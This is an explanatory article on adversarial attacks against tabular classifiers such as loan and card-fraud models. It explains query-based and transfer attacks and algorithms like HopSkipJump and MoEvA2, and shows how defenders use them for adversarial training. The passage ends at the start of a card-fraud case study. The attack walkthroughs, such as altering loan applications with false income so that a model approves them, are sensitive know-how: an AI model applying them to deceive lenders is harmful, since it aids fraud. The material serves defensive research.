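# Adversarial training with query-based attacks, and whether it protects against transfer attacks

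## Query-based attacks, transfer attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. The defender attacks the model, collects the altered inputs that it misclassifies, and trains it to classify them correctly. How much this helps depends on how closely the defender's attacks resemble later ones, which can be quite different. For example, a bank can run unlimited test applications through its own loan model, while a dishonest applicant may get only one try and will prepare for it on a different model.

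### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. According to a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers described such inputs for spam filters in 2004, and two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks in 2013. Most of the work since then has been on images, where the changes can be too faint for a person to see.

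Banks, hospitals and insurers mostly work with tabular data, which consists of records in rows and columns. Each column, called a "feature", holds one kind of fact. The running example here comes from *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019). A customer applies to a bank for a loan, and a model recommends rejecting the application. The customer resubmits it with some false entries, perhaps a slightly higher income, and the model recommends approving it.

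Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tried this on nearly 400,000 loan records from the American lending platform Lending Club. Their attacks changed only entries that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as annual income, debt-to-income ratio and revolving credit balance. The attacks aimed to get borrowers who had defaulted labelled "fully paid". Against a simple model with no defence, they reduced the number of predicted defaults from about 17,200 to 15,900, or roughly 7%.

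In the usual definition, $x$ is the original row, $y$ is its correct label, $x'$ is the altered row and $f$ is the model. The altered row is an adversarial example if $f(x') \neq y$ and $\|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon$. The second condition limits the size of the change to $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The value of $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p = 0$ it is the number of features that changed, with $p = 2$ the straight-line distance between the two rows, and with $p = \infty$ the largest change to any one feature.

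### Two ways to attack a model from outside

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can therefore use a gradient-based attack. The gradient is a set of derivatives that show how much the model's error would grow or shrink if each feature changed a little, and the attacker uses it to decide how to change the features. Few outsiders have this access, and NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test models against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker, like the loan applicant, knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most send inputs and read the answers. NIST calls everything in between "gray-box".

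In a query-based attack, the attacker repeatedly sends a row to the target model, the one they want to fool, and adjusts the row after each answer. They stop when the model gives the wrong answer and the altered row is as close to the original as they can get it. Some of these attacks use the model's confidence score, and others need only the label. The attacker needs no data apart from the original row, but often needs a very large number of queries. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, ran two query-based attacks on models built from decision trees. The average number of queries per adversarial example ranged from about 275 to more than 120,000, depending on the attack, the dataset and the target. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Nobody can file thousands of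 loan applications without attracting attention, but a bank can query its own model as often as it likes. For that reason, Itzhakev and colleagues regard query-based attacks as a practical way for defenders to generate examples to train on.

In a transfer attack, the attacker does the trial and correction on a different model. They collect data similar to the target's training data, train a surrogate model on it, and run a gradient-based attack on the surrogate, to which they have full access. They send only the finished row to the target, once. The target often makes the same mistake as the surrogate, though this isn't guaranteed. One explanation reported by NIST is that different models learn decision boundaries that partly coincide. The method has worked on a commercial product. Researchers trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it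 to get past the real one.

A transfer attacker needs data to train a surrogate model. Itzhakev and colleagues gave theirs as many rows as the target model had trained on, between 3,320 and 62,848 depending on the dataset, with the same features in the same order. This assumption is generous, since few outsiders hold tens of thousands of intensive-care records. They call the setting black-box, although NIST lists access to identically distributed data among its gray-box assumptions. Training the surrogate and a helper model that ranks the features took about 240 seconds. Building an adversarial example then took less than a tenth of a second, compared with an average of 518 seconds for a query-based example.

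Some attacks combine queries with transfer. An attacker can train the surrogate on the target's outputs, or build an adversarial row on a surrogate and then refine it with queries to the target. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, classes the second kind as hybrid attacks.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

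Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[L_{\text{worst}}(\theta,x,y)\bigr] \qquad\text{where}\qquad L_{\text{worst}}(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

In the loan case, $x$ is an application as the applicant first filed it, and $y$ is its correct label. $D$ is the population from which applications come, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that population. $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which training adjusts. $\delta$ is the change an attacker makes to the application, and $S$ is the set of changes the perturbation budget allows. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label, and $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest loss that any allowed change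 to the application can cause.

In the formula's inner step, the attacker finds the allowed change to each application that causes the highest loss. In the outer step, the defender then chooses the parameters that minimize the average of these losses. Ordinary training has only the outer step and uses the applications unchanged.

The formula does not depend on how an attacker finds $\delta$. If the loss is small for every change in $S$, then no change in $S$ fools the model, so a perfect solution would protect against both query-based and transfer attacks that stay within the budget. In practice, the defender seldom finds the worst change for each row and instead trains on the changes that a particular attack finds. This lowers the loss at the points that attack reaches, but only testing can show whether the loss has also fallen in the rest of $S$.

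Defenders vary in how much effort they put into the inner step. In adversarial retraining, the simplest version, they generate adversarial examples once, add them to the training set and train again. Mądry and colleagues instead generate new examples throughout training, so that these always target the current model. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) describes adversarial training as still the gold standard among training-time defences. It requires a lot of computation, though, and NIST notes that it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

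### Why tabular data differ from images

Pixels are all numbers on one scale, and a picture with slightly different pixels is still a picture. A loan record mixes sums of money, whole-number counts, yes-or-no entries and categories such as the purpose of the loan. Adding 0.3 to "home owner" doesn't produce a record that a bank could receive. An attacker also cannot change certain features, such as a date of birth, or can change them only with great difficulty.

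Then there are features that depend on other features. Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A patient who weighs 80 kg and stands 1.80 m tall has an index of 24.7. An attacker who lowers the weight to 70 kg has to lower the index to 21.6 as well, or the record contradicts itself. Loans have the same kind of arithmetic in them. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the formula that ties the instalment $I$ to the loan amount $A$, the interest rate per period $R$ and the number of periods $T$:

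$$I = \frac{A\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of about 332 over 36 months, or about 222 over 60 months. An application that changes the term from 36 to 60 months but keeps the instalment at 332 describes an impossible loan, which a short validation script would catch.

Rules of this sort are called feature constraints. In their version of the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues counted 94 limits on the values of features, 19 features that an applicant cannot change and 10 relations between features. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard gradient-based attack from image research, on a neural network that screened applications. The attack fooled the network on 22% of the rejected applications they tried, but none of the altered applications satisfied the constraints. The constraints alone did not protect the network, since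 a search procedure that the researchers designed around them found valid adversarial examples for 97% of the applications.

A row can satisfy every constraint and still look wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a reported income that does not fit the applicant's employment status or declared expenses. This breaks no constraint, but a loan officer or an automated check could flag it. Coherence is the degree to which an altered row keeps the relations between features found in real data, whereas a constraint is either satisfied or broken. Some of these relations are hard to write down. Itzhakev and colleagues point out that a high credit score is associated with approval almost regardless of other features, while the outcome for applicants with a low score depends on features such as income and debt.

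The size of a change means less in a table than in an image. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, the fewest possible, but it also makes the applicant a worse risk, so a rejection would now be correct and not a mistake by the model. A large change can also matter little. Ballet and colleagues built an attack that mostly changes features a human expert would hardly check. Measured by plain distance, its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, an attack from image research, but they were smaller than DeepFool's when each feature was weighted by its importance.

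### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a bank's model classifies 90 of 100 old applications correctly. An attacker alters those 90, and the model then misclassifies 27 of them. The attack success rate is 27 out of 90, or 30%. Robust accuracy is 63% if the bank counts all 100 applications, because the 10 original errors are still errors, and 70% if it counts only the 90. The two measures add up to 100% only in the second case, where both cover only inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues state this condition explicitly, and figures from different papers are hard to compare without checking whether it holds.

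Transfer attacks involve another choice of denominator. Suppose the attacker uses a surrogate model to alter the same 90 applications, 60 of the altered versions fool the surrogate, and 15 of those 60 also fool the bank's model. The transfer rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%, but the attack succeeded on 15 of the 90 applications the attacker tried, or about 17%. Both figures are correct, but the second is the one to compare with the query-based attack's 30%.

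A bank that hardens its model on query-based examples might see that 30% drop to 5%, but it would not know from this whether the 17% had changed. Zimmer and Karame observe that researchers have tended to develop defences against the two kinds of attack separately.

Itzhakev and colleagues warn that adversarial examples generated by query-based attacks may lack the coherence between features that transfer attacks achieve, so training on them could leave gaps in a model's robustness. This raises the question of whether a model trained to withstand query-based attacks will also withstand an adversarial example that an attacker built on a surrogate and sent only once.

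## Choosing the query-based attack that supplies the training examples

Whether adversarial training with a query-based attack protects against transfer attacks depends partly on which query-based attack the defender uses. Each attack alters rows differently, and a model can learn only from the alterations that the chosen attack produces. The number of queries matters too, since on the same data one attack can take 400 times as many per example as another.

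### Why defenders send queries to a model they own

A bank has full access to its own model, so it could run a white-box attack instead. Gradient-based attacks are usually far quicker than query-based ones, but they don't work on many tabular models. The four common types of model that Itzhakev and colleagues attacked were all ensembles of decision trees. A tree puts a row through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above 40,000, and gives the same output for all rows with the same answers. An ensemble combines many trees, between 40 and 500 in these models.

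The combined output changes in steps. Raising an applicant's income from 38,000 to 39,000 may change nothing, while raising it from 39,900 to 40,100 makes the score jump. The gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps, so an attacker can't use it to decide how to change the input. Simonetto and colleagues left random forests, a common kind of tree ensemble, out of their gradient-based experiments for this reason. A query-based attack needs only the model's outputs, so it can also be run on tree ensembles.

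Feature constraints cause problems for gradient-based attacks even when the model is a neural network. Simonetto and colleagues built a gradient-based attack, C-PGD, that subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken constraint, so that the gradient also moves the row towards satisfying the constraints. This works only for constraints with a well-behaved derivative. A rule such as "if a web address contains 'http', it must also contain a slash" does not have one, so C-PGD has to repair such features separately after each step. C-PGD found valid adversarial examples for only 9.85% of the rejected loan applications, while the search procedure MoEvA2 found them for 97%. On network-traffic data with 360 relations between features, C-PGD found none. The researchers think this happened because the many penalties pulled the gradient in different and sometimes opposite directions.

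Gradient-based attacks can also give misleading results. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut their success rate from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but only because it flattened the gradients they followed. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) attacked distilled networks with queries alone and still fooled them. On handwritten digits, the changes needed were hardly larger than on undefended networks. On small colour photographs, they were about twice as large, measured by squared distance, but still tiny. A defender who tests a hardened network only with gradient-based attacks could overestimate its robustness, as the inventors of distillation did.

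### The boundary attack

Brendel and colleagues designed the boundary attack for attackers who see only the model's final label. It minimises the straight-line distance between the altered row and the original while keeping the altered row misclassified.

Suppose a bank runs the attack on a rejected loan application. The bank first draws random rows until the model approves one. This row probably looks nothing like the application, but it is on the approved side of the decision boundary, and every later starting point will be too. The bank then takes a small random step that keeps the row at the same distance from the application, and queries the model. If the model still approves, the bank moves the row slightly towards the application and queries again. If the model approves this row too, it becomes the new starting point. After a rejection at either stage, the bank returns to the previous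 starting point and tries another random step.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it goes. Close up, most decision boundaries look nearly flat, so about half of all short sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the sideways step is too long and the attack shortens it. The attack also shortens the step towards the original as the row gets closer, and stops when that step is negligible.

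This procedure wastes many queries because a failed step provides almost no information. On ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, Brendel and colleagues needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to run the attack to completion. DeepFool, which uses gradients, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. The query-based attack needs far fewer queries if the attacker stops as soon as the change to the image is too small to see.

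The starting point also affects how many features the attack changes. Every changeable feature begins at a random value, and the attack moves the whole row towards the original but isn't designed to restore any one feature exactly. As a result, almost the entire row changes. Itzhakev and colleagues used two query-based attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, on a dataset of Twitter users labelled hateful or not hateful. The attacks changed around 103 of the 109 features that an attacker could change.

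### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, *HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019) also needs only labels and minimises distance, but it makes use of the queries that fail. It starts from a misclassified row, as the boundary attack does, and then repeats three steps.

1. Binary search. The attacker tries the point halfway between the misclassified row and the original, keeps whichever half contains the decision boundary, and repeats until the row sits just on the wrong side.
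2. Direction. The attacker sends a batch of probes, which are copies of this row with a small random shift, and uses the labels to estimate which way leads deeper into the wrong side.
3. Step. The attacker moves the row in that direction, and halves the length of the move until the model misclassifies the result. The next binary search then brings the row back towards the original from a better angle.

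The estimate in the second step is

$$\widehat{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)-\bar{\phi}\bigr)\,u_b$$

Here $x_t$ is the row at the boundary in round $t$, $B$ is the number of probes, $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\delta$ is the size of the shift. The value of $\phi$ is $+1$ if the model misclassifies the probe and $-1$ otherwise, and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average of these values. $S$ is the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one. The attacker sees only whether $S$ is positive.

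An attack on a rejected application with two features, income and debt, might use four probes. The model approves the probe with a higher income and the one with a lower debt, and rejects the other two. The estimate adds the directions of the approved probes and subtracts those of the rejected ones, so all four move it towards higher income or lower debt. The result is $(2/3, -2/3)$, which means raising income and lowering debt in equal measure. Subtracting $\bar{\phi}$ makes no difference here because there are as many approvals as rejections. In practice, the binary search leaves the row slightly on the wrong side, so more probes return $+1$, and the subtraction reduces noise in the estimate.

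Chen and colleagues prove that the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient satisfies

$$\cos\angle \;\ge\; 1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S\|_2^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. As the probes get smaller, the right-hand side approaches 1 and the estimate lines up with the gradient. The proof assumes a smooth model with a gradient that is not zero at the boundary. Tree ensembles do not meet that condition, so the guarantee does not cover the models that most need a query-based attack. If the probes are too small to cross any threshold in the trees, every answer is the same and the estimate is zero. Itzhakev and colleagues nevertheless fooled tree ensembles with HopSkipJump on at least 97.9% of rows in two of their datasets, and on 50% to 68% in the third.

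With the same number of queries, HopSkipJump finds adversarial images closer to the original than the boundary attack does. When Chen and colleagues compared the two on small colour photographs, the median distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the boundary attack. After 20,000 queries, it was 0.13 for HopSkipJump and 0.27 for the boundary attack. HopSkipJump also has a version that minimises the largest change to any one feature. It uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient estimate, so each step changes every feature by the same amount.

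### Square Attack

A defender seldom has to work from labels alone. A bank, for example, can read its own model's scores, which show whether a change that failed to alter the label still brought the input closer to being misclassified. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes random changes to the input and keeps only those that worsen the score for the correct class.

The quantity to minimise is the margin

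$$L(f(x'),y) = f_y(x') - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x')$$

which is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class. When it drops below zero, the model misclassifies the input and the attack stops. Distance does not appear in the formula. The attacker fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and uses nearly all of it at every step.

The best-known version limits the largest change to any pixel. It begins by adding vertical stripes to the image, which shift each pixel up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. In each round it picks a square at a random position and shifts all pixels in the square by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with one sign per colour channel. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. Nearly every pixel in the finished image is at the edge of its allowed range. On ImageNet, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on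 average than the best earlier attack of its kind. The attack uses no gradients, so flattening the model's gradients does not stop it.

Much of that efficiency comes from the squares, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose because image networks process small patches of neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring columns in a loan table aren't related in this way. A bank could keep the random search and change a few random columns in each round, but it couldn't predict the reduction in queries from the results on photographs. The fixed budget also suits tables poorly, because if all features run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.1, no allowed change can switch a yes-or-no entry.

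For training, a fixed budget has an advantage. The inner step of the formula by Mądry and colleagues finds the change within the budget that causes the highest loss. The boundary attack and HopSkipJump look for the nearest misclassified row, which the model gets only just wrong. Square Attack pushes the score in the direction the formula requires, but a defender who wants the highest loss has to keep it running after the first success.

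### MoEvA2

Simonetto and colleagues designed MoEvA2, which some papers write as MOEVA, for data with feature constraints. It needs the model's score and a written list of the constraints, and it minimises three quantities at once:

$$g_1(x') = h(x'), \qquad g_2(x') = \|x'-x\|_p, \qquad g_3(x') = \sum_{\omega\in\Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x',\omega)$$

In the loan case, $h(x')$ is the model's estimated probability that the application belongs in the "reject" class. $g_2$ is the distance from the original application $x$, and $g_3$ is the sum of the penalties for all constraints $\omega$ in the list $\Omega$. An altered application counts as a success if $g_1$ is below the model's rejection threshold, $g_2$ is within the perturbation budget and $g_3$ is exactly zero.

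Each type of constraint has its own penalty. If two values must be equal, the penalty is the difference between them. If $a$ may not exceed $b$, as with the number of open accounts and the total number of accounts, the penalty is $a-b$ when $a$ is larger and zero otherwise. If satisfying either of two rules is enough, the penalty is the smaller of their two penalties. For example, if an attacker lowers only the instalment on the 36-month loan of 10,000, from 332 to 300, the penalty is 32. Lowering the loan to about 9,030 as well removes the penalty. Because the penalty shrinks gradually as the row gets closer to being valid, the search can work towards satisfying a broken constraint without derivatives.

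The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the original application, because that application already satisfies every constraint. In each generation it combines pairs of candidates by swapping stretches of their features, makes small random changes to the offspring, and queries the model for their scores. It then chooses which candidates to keep by comparing them on rejection score, distance and penalty separately. Suppose candidate A has a rejection score of 0.6, a distance of 0.1 and no penalty, while candidate B has a score of 0.3, the same distance and a penalty of 5. B has a better score but a higher penalty than A, so both can stay. A third candidate with a score of 0.7, a distance of 0.2 and no penalty is worse than A on two measures and better on none, so it is one of the first the search discards. The defender therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how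 heavily to weigh a broken constraint against a larger change.

MoEvA2 starts from the original row and makes random changes to it, so any features it hasn't changed keep their original values. The boundary attack and HopSkipJump instead start from a random row and move towards the original. MoEvA2's search also ends with a set of candidates from which the defender can choose. For their training examples, Simonetto and colleagues took the candidate that the model misclassified with the most confidence. This is again closer to what the training formula requires than a row just across the boundary.

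The budget still limits what the examples can cover. Simonetto and colleagues limited attacks on the loan model to a straight-line distance of 0.2, with every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching a yes-or-no entry changes it by 1, more than the budget allows, so these examples never include an applicant who lies about such an entry.

### Keeping altered rows valid

The boundary attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack were all developed in image research, and the only constraint they place on a row is a permitted range for each value. Itzhakev and colleagues adapted the first two by using four operations to correct the row during the search.

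- Clipping moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, so that an age cannot become negative.
- Rounding turns 6.4 open accounts into 6 and a yes-or-no entry of 0.8 into 1.
- Freezing restores the features that an attacker cannot change.
- Repair recalculates features that depend on others.

A dependent feature is easy to repair when it has a formula, as body mass index and loan instalments do. Some features have no formula that an attacker could apply. The intensive-care data that Itzhakev and colleagues used include codes from a clinical scoring system, which depend partly on measurements that are not in the table. For two of these codes and two blood-pressure features, they trained regression models on genuine patient records to predict each feature from other features in the record. Whenever the attack changed a row, they replaced the four features with the predictions.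 Each prediction is only a typical value, however. The method also requires that the defender already know which features depend on others, and that the dependent features not depend on one another.

A category such as loan purpose is usually encoded as a separate yes-or-no column for each option, but an attack can then select two purposes at once. Itzhakev and colleagues instead gave each option a number in a single column, so that rounding always gives exactly one option. The drawback is that the numbers impose an arbitrary order, in which option 3 counts as closer to option 4 than to option 9.

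Corrections can also undo the attack. Suppose a lender offers terms of 36 or 60 months, and the original application is for 10,000 over 60 months with an instalment of 222. The attack changes the term to 47 months and the instalment to 240, and the model approves the application. Rounding then changes the term to 36 months, the nearest one on offer, and repair raises the instalment to 332. The attack never tested this corrected row on the model, which may well reject it. A defender therefore has to query the model again after every correction and discard the rows that no longer fool it.

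Simonetto and colleagues showed that correcting invalid rows only after the attack can fail completely. They ran an ordinary gradient-based attack on two neural networks, then used a mathematical solver to find the nearest valid row to each result. On the network-traffic data, the solver made every row valid, but none fooled the model. On the loan data, it found valid rows within the budget for only 2.43% of the applications, and none of those fooled the model either. MoEvA2 avoids this problem by accounting for validity during the search. It handles ranges and frozen features whenever it makes a random change, and uses the penalty to handle relations between features.

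### How many queries an example takes

Itzhakev and colleagues counted the queries on three datasets: the Twitter users, the intensive-care patients, and video streams that the model classifies as high or low resolution. The ranges below cover the averages for their four target models.

| Dataset | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 275–310 | 120,243–120,361 |
| Intensive-care patients | 902–3,532 | 119,231–121,633 |
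| Video streams | 57,628–60,173 | 16,311–118,374 |

On the Twitter data, the boundary attack took about 300 queries and HopSkipJump about 120,000. Itzhakev and colleagues let each attack run until its own stopping rule ended it. The boundary attack stopped early on the Twitter and intensive-care data, and generally left the rows further from the originals than HopSkipJump did. These query counts therefore aren't directly comparable with the results of Chen and colleagues, who found HopSkipJump more efficient on images by giving both attacks the same number of queries and comparing the distances.

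The figure of 120,000 probably says more about the settings than about the data. HopSkipJump increases the number of probes with the square root of the round number. Itzhakev and colleagues started with 500 probes and allowed 50 rounds, which comes to

$$500 \times (\sqrt{1}+\sqrt{2}+\dots+\sqrt{50}) \approx 119{,}500$$

This almost matches the counts for the first two datasets, where the attack seems to have used its full allowance on nearly every row. The boundary attack appears to have done the same on the video data, since its limit of 3,000 rounds with 20 trials each comes to 60,000. With 10 rounds and Chen and colleagues' default of 100 initial probes, HopSkipJump would need only about 2,250 queries for the probes. The rows would be further from the originals, so a defender would have to test whether they were still close enough to be useful for training.

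MoEvA2 makes one query per new candidate, so the number of queries grows with the number of generations. Simonetto and colleagues used 100 generations and succeeded on 97.48% of loan applications, though 50 would have been enough for 95.45%. On the network-traffic data, 100 generations succeeded on only 12.92% of rows, while 500 succeeded on 99.48%. A defender who copies the number of generations from one dataset to another could easily conclude that a vulnerable model is safe.

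Newer attacks save queries by concentrating on the features that matter most to the model. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for tabular data that needs only the model's predicted labels. The attack ranks the features by SHAP values, a standard estimate of each feature's contribution to a prediction. It then makes random changes, mostly to high-ranking features, and enlarges them until the label flips. A binary search finds the boundary between the last correctly classified row and the first misclassified one. The attack then moves one feature at a time back towards its original value, keeping each move if the model still misclassifies the row.

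With a limit of 10 iterations, this attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on eight models, including tree ensembles, and five datasets. On credit-card applications, it took all 10 iterations on average against seven of the eight models. The number of queries can be much higher, because the last stage alone can take several for each feature. For a table with 20 features and up to 10 adjustments to each, that stage could take up to 200 queries. The iteration counts also leave out the work of computing SHAP values, which is hard for an outsider who sees only labels. A bank can compute them directly from its own model, so the attack may suit defenders better than attackers.

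Two of the five datasets make the success rates look better than they are. In one, the model predicts which way a balance scale tips from the weights on it, and in the other, it predicts who won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. Moving a weight or a piece can change the correct answer, and then the model's new label is not a mistake. Kazoom and colleagues' success rates on credit-card applications, between 95.7% and 100%, are more informative for a bank.

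### How long it takes to build a training set

The times that Itzhakev and colleagues measured for single examples add up very differently over a whole training set. In a transfer attack the training happens only once, and each further example costs 0.08 seconds to build and about 3 seconds to send to the target model. If a defender makes 1,000 examples one after another, the totals are:

- query-based attack: 1,000 × 518.4 seconds = 518,400 seconds, or six days
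- transfer attack: 240 seconds of training + 1,000 × 3.08 seconds ≈ 3,320 seconds, or about 55 minutes

Neither total includes failed attempts, and both depend heavily on the setup. The 518 seconds is an average over attacks whose query counts differ by a factor of hundreds, including HopSkipJump, which was allowed many probes. Everything ran on one desktop computer without a dedicated graphics card. Rows can be processed independently, so a defender with 16 such machines could finish the query-based set in nine hours. The 240 seconds of training would change with the size of the surrogate's dataset and network.

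The 3 seconds reported for a target query is hard to reconcile with the other times. At that speed, 120,000 queries would take more than four days, but they reportedly took 518 seconds, so each query in the query-based attacks must have taken only thousandths of a second. If the transfer attack's queries were as fast, its total time would fall to about five and a half minutes. The reported times therefore probably understate the transfer attack's advantage.

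Taking six days to generate 1,000 examples may be acceptable for adversarial retraining, but the method of Mądry and colleagues needs new examples throughout training. Generating ten sets of 1,000 would take two months on the same computer.

Attacks that respect constraints are also slower than gradient-based ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues timed several attacks on a malware detector in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). A standard gradient-based attack took 0.002 seconds per example, MoEvA2 took 36 seconds, and AIMED, which modifies the malware file itself and keeps it working, took 45.3 seconds. Generating 1,000 examples would therefore take 2 seconds, 10 hours and about 12.6 hours, respectively. The gap was smaller on network traffic, where an attack that satisfies the constraints by construction took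 0.95 seconds and the gradient-based attack took 0.12. The researchers also tested whether the invalid examples, which are faster to generate, can replace the slower, valid ones in training, and found that it depends on the type of data.

In addition to computing time, MoEvA2 requires someone to write the constraints as formulas, which usually takes an expert in the field, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out. A bank that already checks incoming applications against such rules has done much of this work. If its model is a tree ensemble, MoEvA2 is the most natural choice of the four attacks, because it uses scores the bank can already read and does not rely on a later correction to make the rows valid.

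## Training on the examples, and what the training can miss

A defender can run a query-based attack once on the finished model, during the last part of training, or throughout training. Which of these is practical depends on the model, because a neural network can learn from new examples by slightly adjusting its existing parameters, but with some tree ensembles the defender has to build a new model.

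### Three training procedures

Adversarial retraining works with any model:

1. Train the model on the original rows as usual.
2. Attack the finished model, starting from rows in the training set, and keep the altered rows that fool it.
3. Give each altered row the label of the row it came from, and add it to the training set.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set.

Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened a random forest this way, using examples built from 1,500 malware files. The trees in a random forest are independent and have no shared parameters to adjust, so step 4 regrows all of them. Nobody has attacked the new model yet, and it may have weak points of its own.

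Adversarial fine-tuning continues the training of a neural network:

1. Train the network on the original rows for several epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set.
2. Attack the network as it now stands to get an adversarial example for each row.
3. Train for one more epoch on the adversarial examples alone, starting from the current parameters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining epochs.

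Dyrmishi and colleagues trained their text classifiers for one ordinary epoch and four adversarial ones. The main attraction of fine-tuning is that it takes less computation than training on adversarial examples throughout. They report that training a network that way takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. If an adversarial epoch takes as much computation as nine ordinary ones, ten adversarial epochs take as much as 90 ordinary epochs, while eight ordinary epochs followed by two adversarial ones take as much as 26.

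The third procedure generates fresh examples throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues do:

1. Draw a small batch of training rows.
2. Attack every row in the batch, using the network's current parameters.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered rows.
4. Draw the next batch and attack again, because step 3 has changed the network.

Step 3 relies on a result called Danskin's theorem. If $\delta^*$ is the allowed change that causes the highest loss, then

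$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

A defender who wants to lower the worst-case loss can train on the worst-case example as if it were an ordinary one. The theorem that justifies this assumes a smooth loss and an exact worst case. Real networks and attacks don't meet these assumptions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily. On small colour photographs, they used seven attack steps per image, so each update took about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

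This procedure suits neural networks and fast attacks. Some researchers speed it up by reusing earlier work. *DeepTrust* (2025), which concerns Android malware, adapts one such method to yes-or-no features. The method starts with no change to the input and accumulates changes over successive steps instead of restarting the attack each time.

Gradient-boosted trees fall between the two kinds of model. Boosting adds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A defender can therefore attack a partly built ensemble, add trees trained on the resulting adversarial examples, and attack again.

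### Labels, budget, class balance and validity

An adversarial example normally keeps the label of the original row. This is safe in fraud detection, since a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent after the thief halves the amount. It is riskier for loans. If a borrower who later defaulted had falsely claimed an income of 60,000 instead of 40,000, "default" would still be the right label. But the row doesn't show that the income is false, and similar rows come from honest applicants who do earn 60,000. If the bank trains on very large changes, its model may reject good borrowers.

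The perturbation budget limits this damage, but a small budget leaves more attacks uncovered. The measure of distance also matters. Simonetto and colleagues suggest using the largest single change ($p=\infty$) for continuous features, the sum of the changes ($p=1$) for yes-or-no features, and straight-line distance ($p=2$) for a mixture of the two.

Attackers usually want only one kind of mistake, such as getting a bad loan approved, so defenders often attack only the rows labelled "reject". Adding the altered copies to the training data changes the class balance. If 2,000 of a bank's 10,000 training applications are rejections, adding one altered copy of each raises the share of rejections from 20% to 33%. The new model may then reject more applications of every kind, which raises its robust accuracy without making it better at recognising false entries. The bank can avoid this by replacing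 the original rows with the altered copies, or by giving rejections less weight.

Many datasets have imbalanced classes even before any attack. Itzhakev and colleagues duplicated rows of the rarer class in their training data. A defender who does this can attack each copy from a different random start to get several different adversarial examples from each original row.

Training can also fail completely. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) trained five types of neural network on adversarial loan applications. The accuracy of one, TabNet, fell from 67.4% to 0.0% on unaltered applications. This figure probably covers only applications that should have been rejected, and TabNet had probably begun to approve everything, since a network that gave every application the same answer would still be right about one of the two classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained small image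 networks against a strong attack, those networks similarly gave the same answer for every image.

A model trained on invalid rows can learn to detect the errors that make them invalid. Suppose an attack changes the terms of loans without recalculating the instalments. The model can classify all of these examples correctly by learning to reject any loan whose instalment doesn't match its terms, but this doesn't help against an attacker who recalculates the instalments. For this reason too, the bank should train only on valid rows.

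### A worked design for card fraud

In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) designed a full training loop for a card fraud detection model. They used about 34 million online payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Many of the model's features are totals and counts over time, such as the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours. A fraudster cannot edit these features directly, but they change when the fraudster changes something else.

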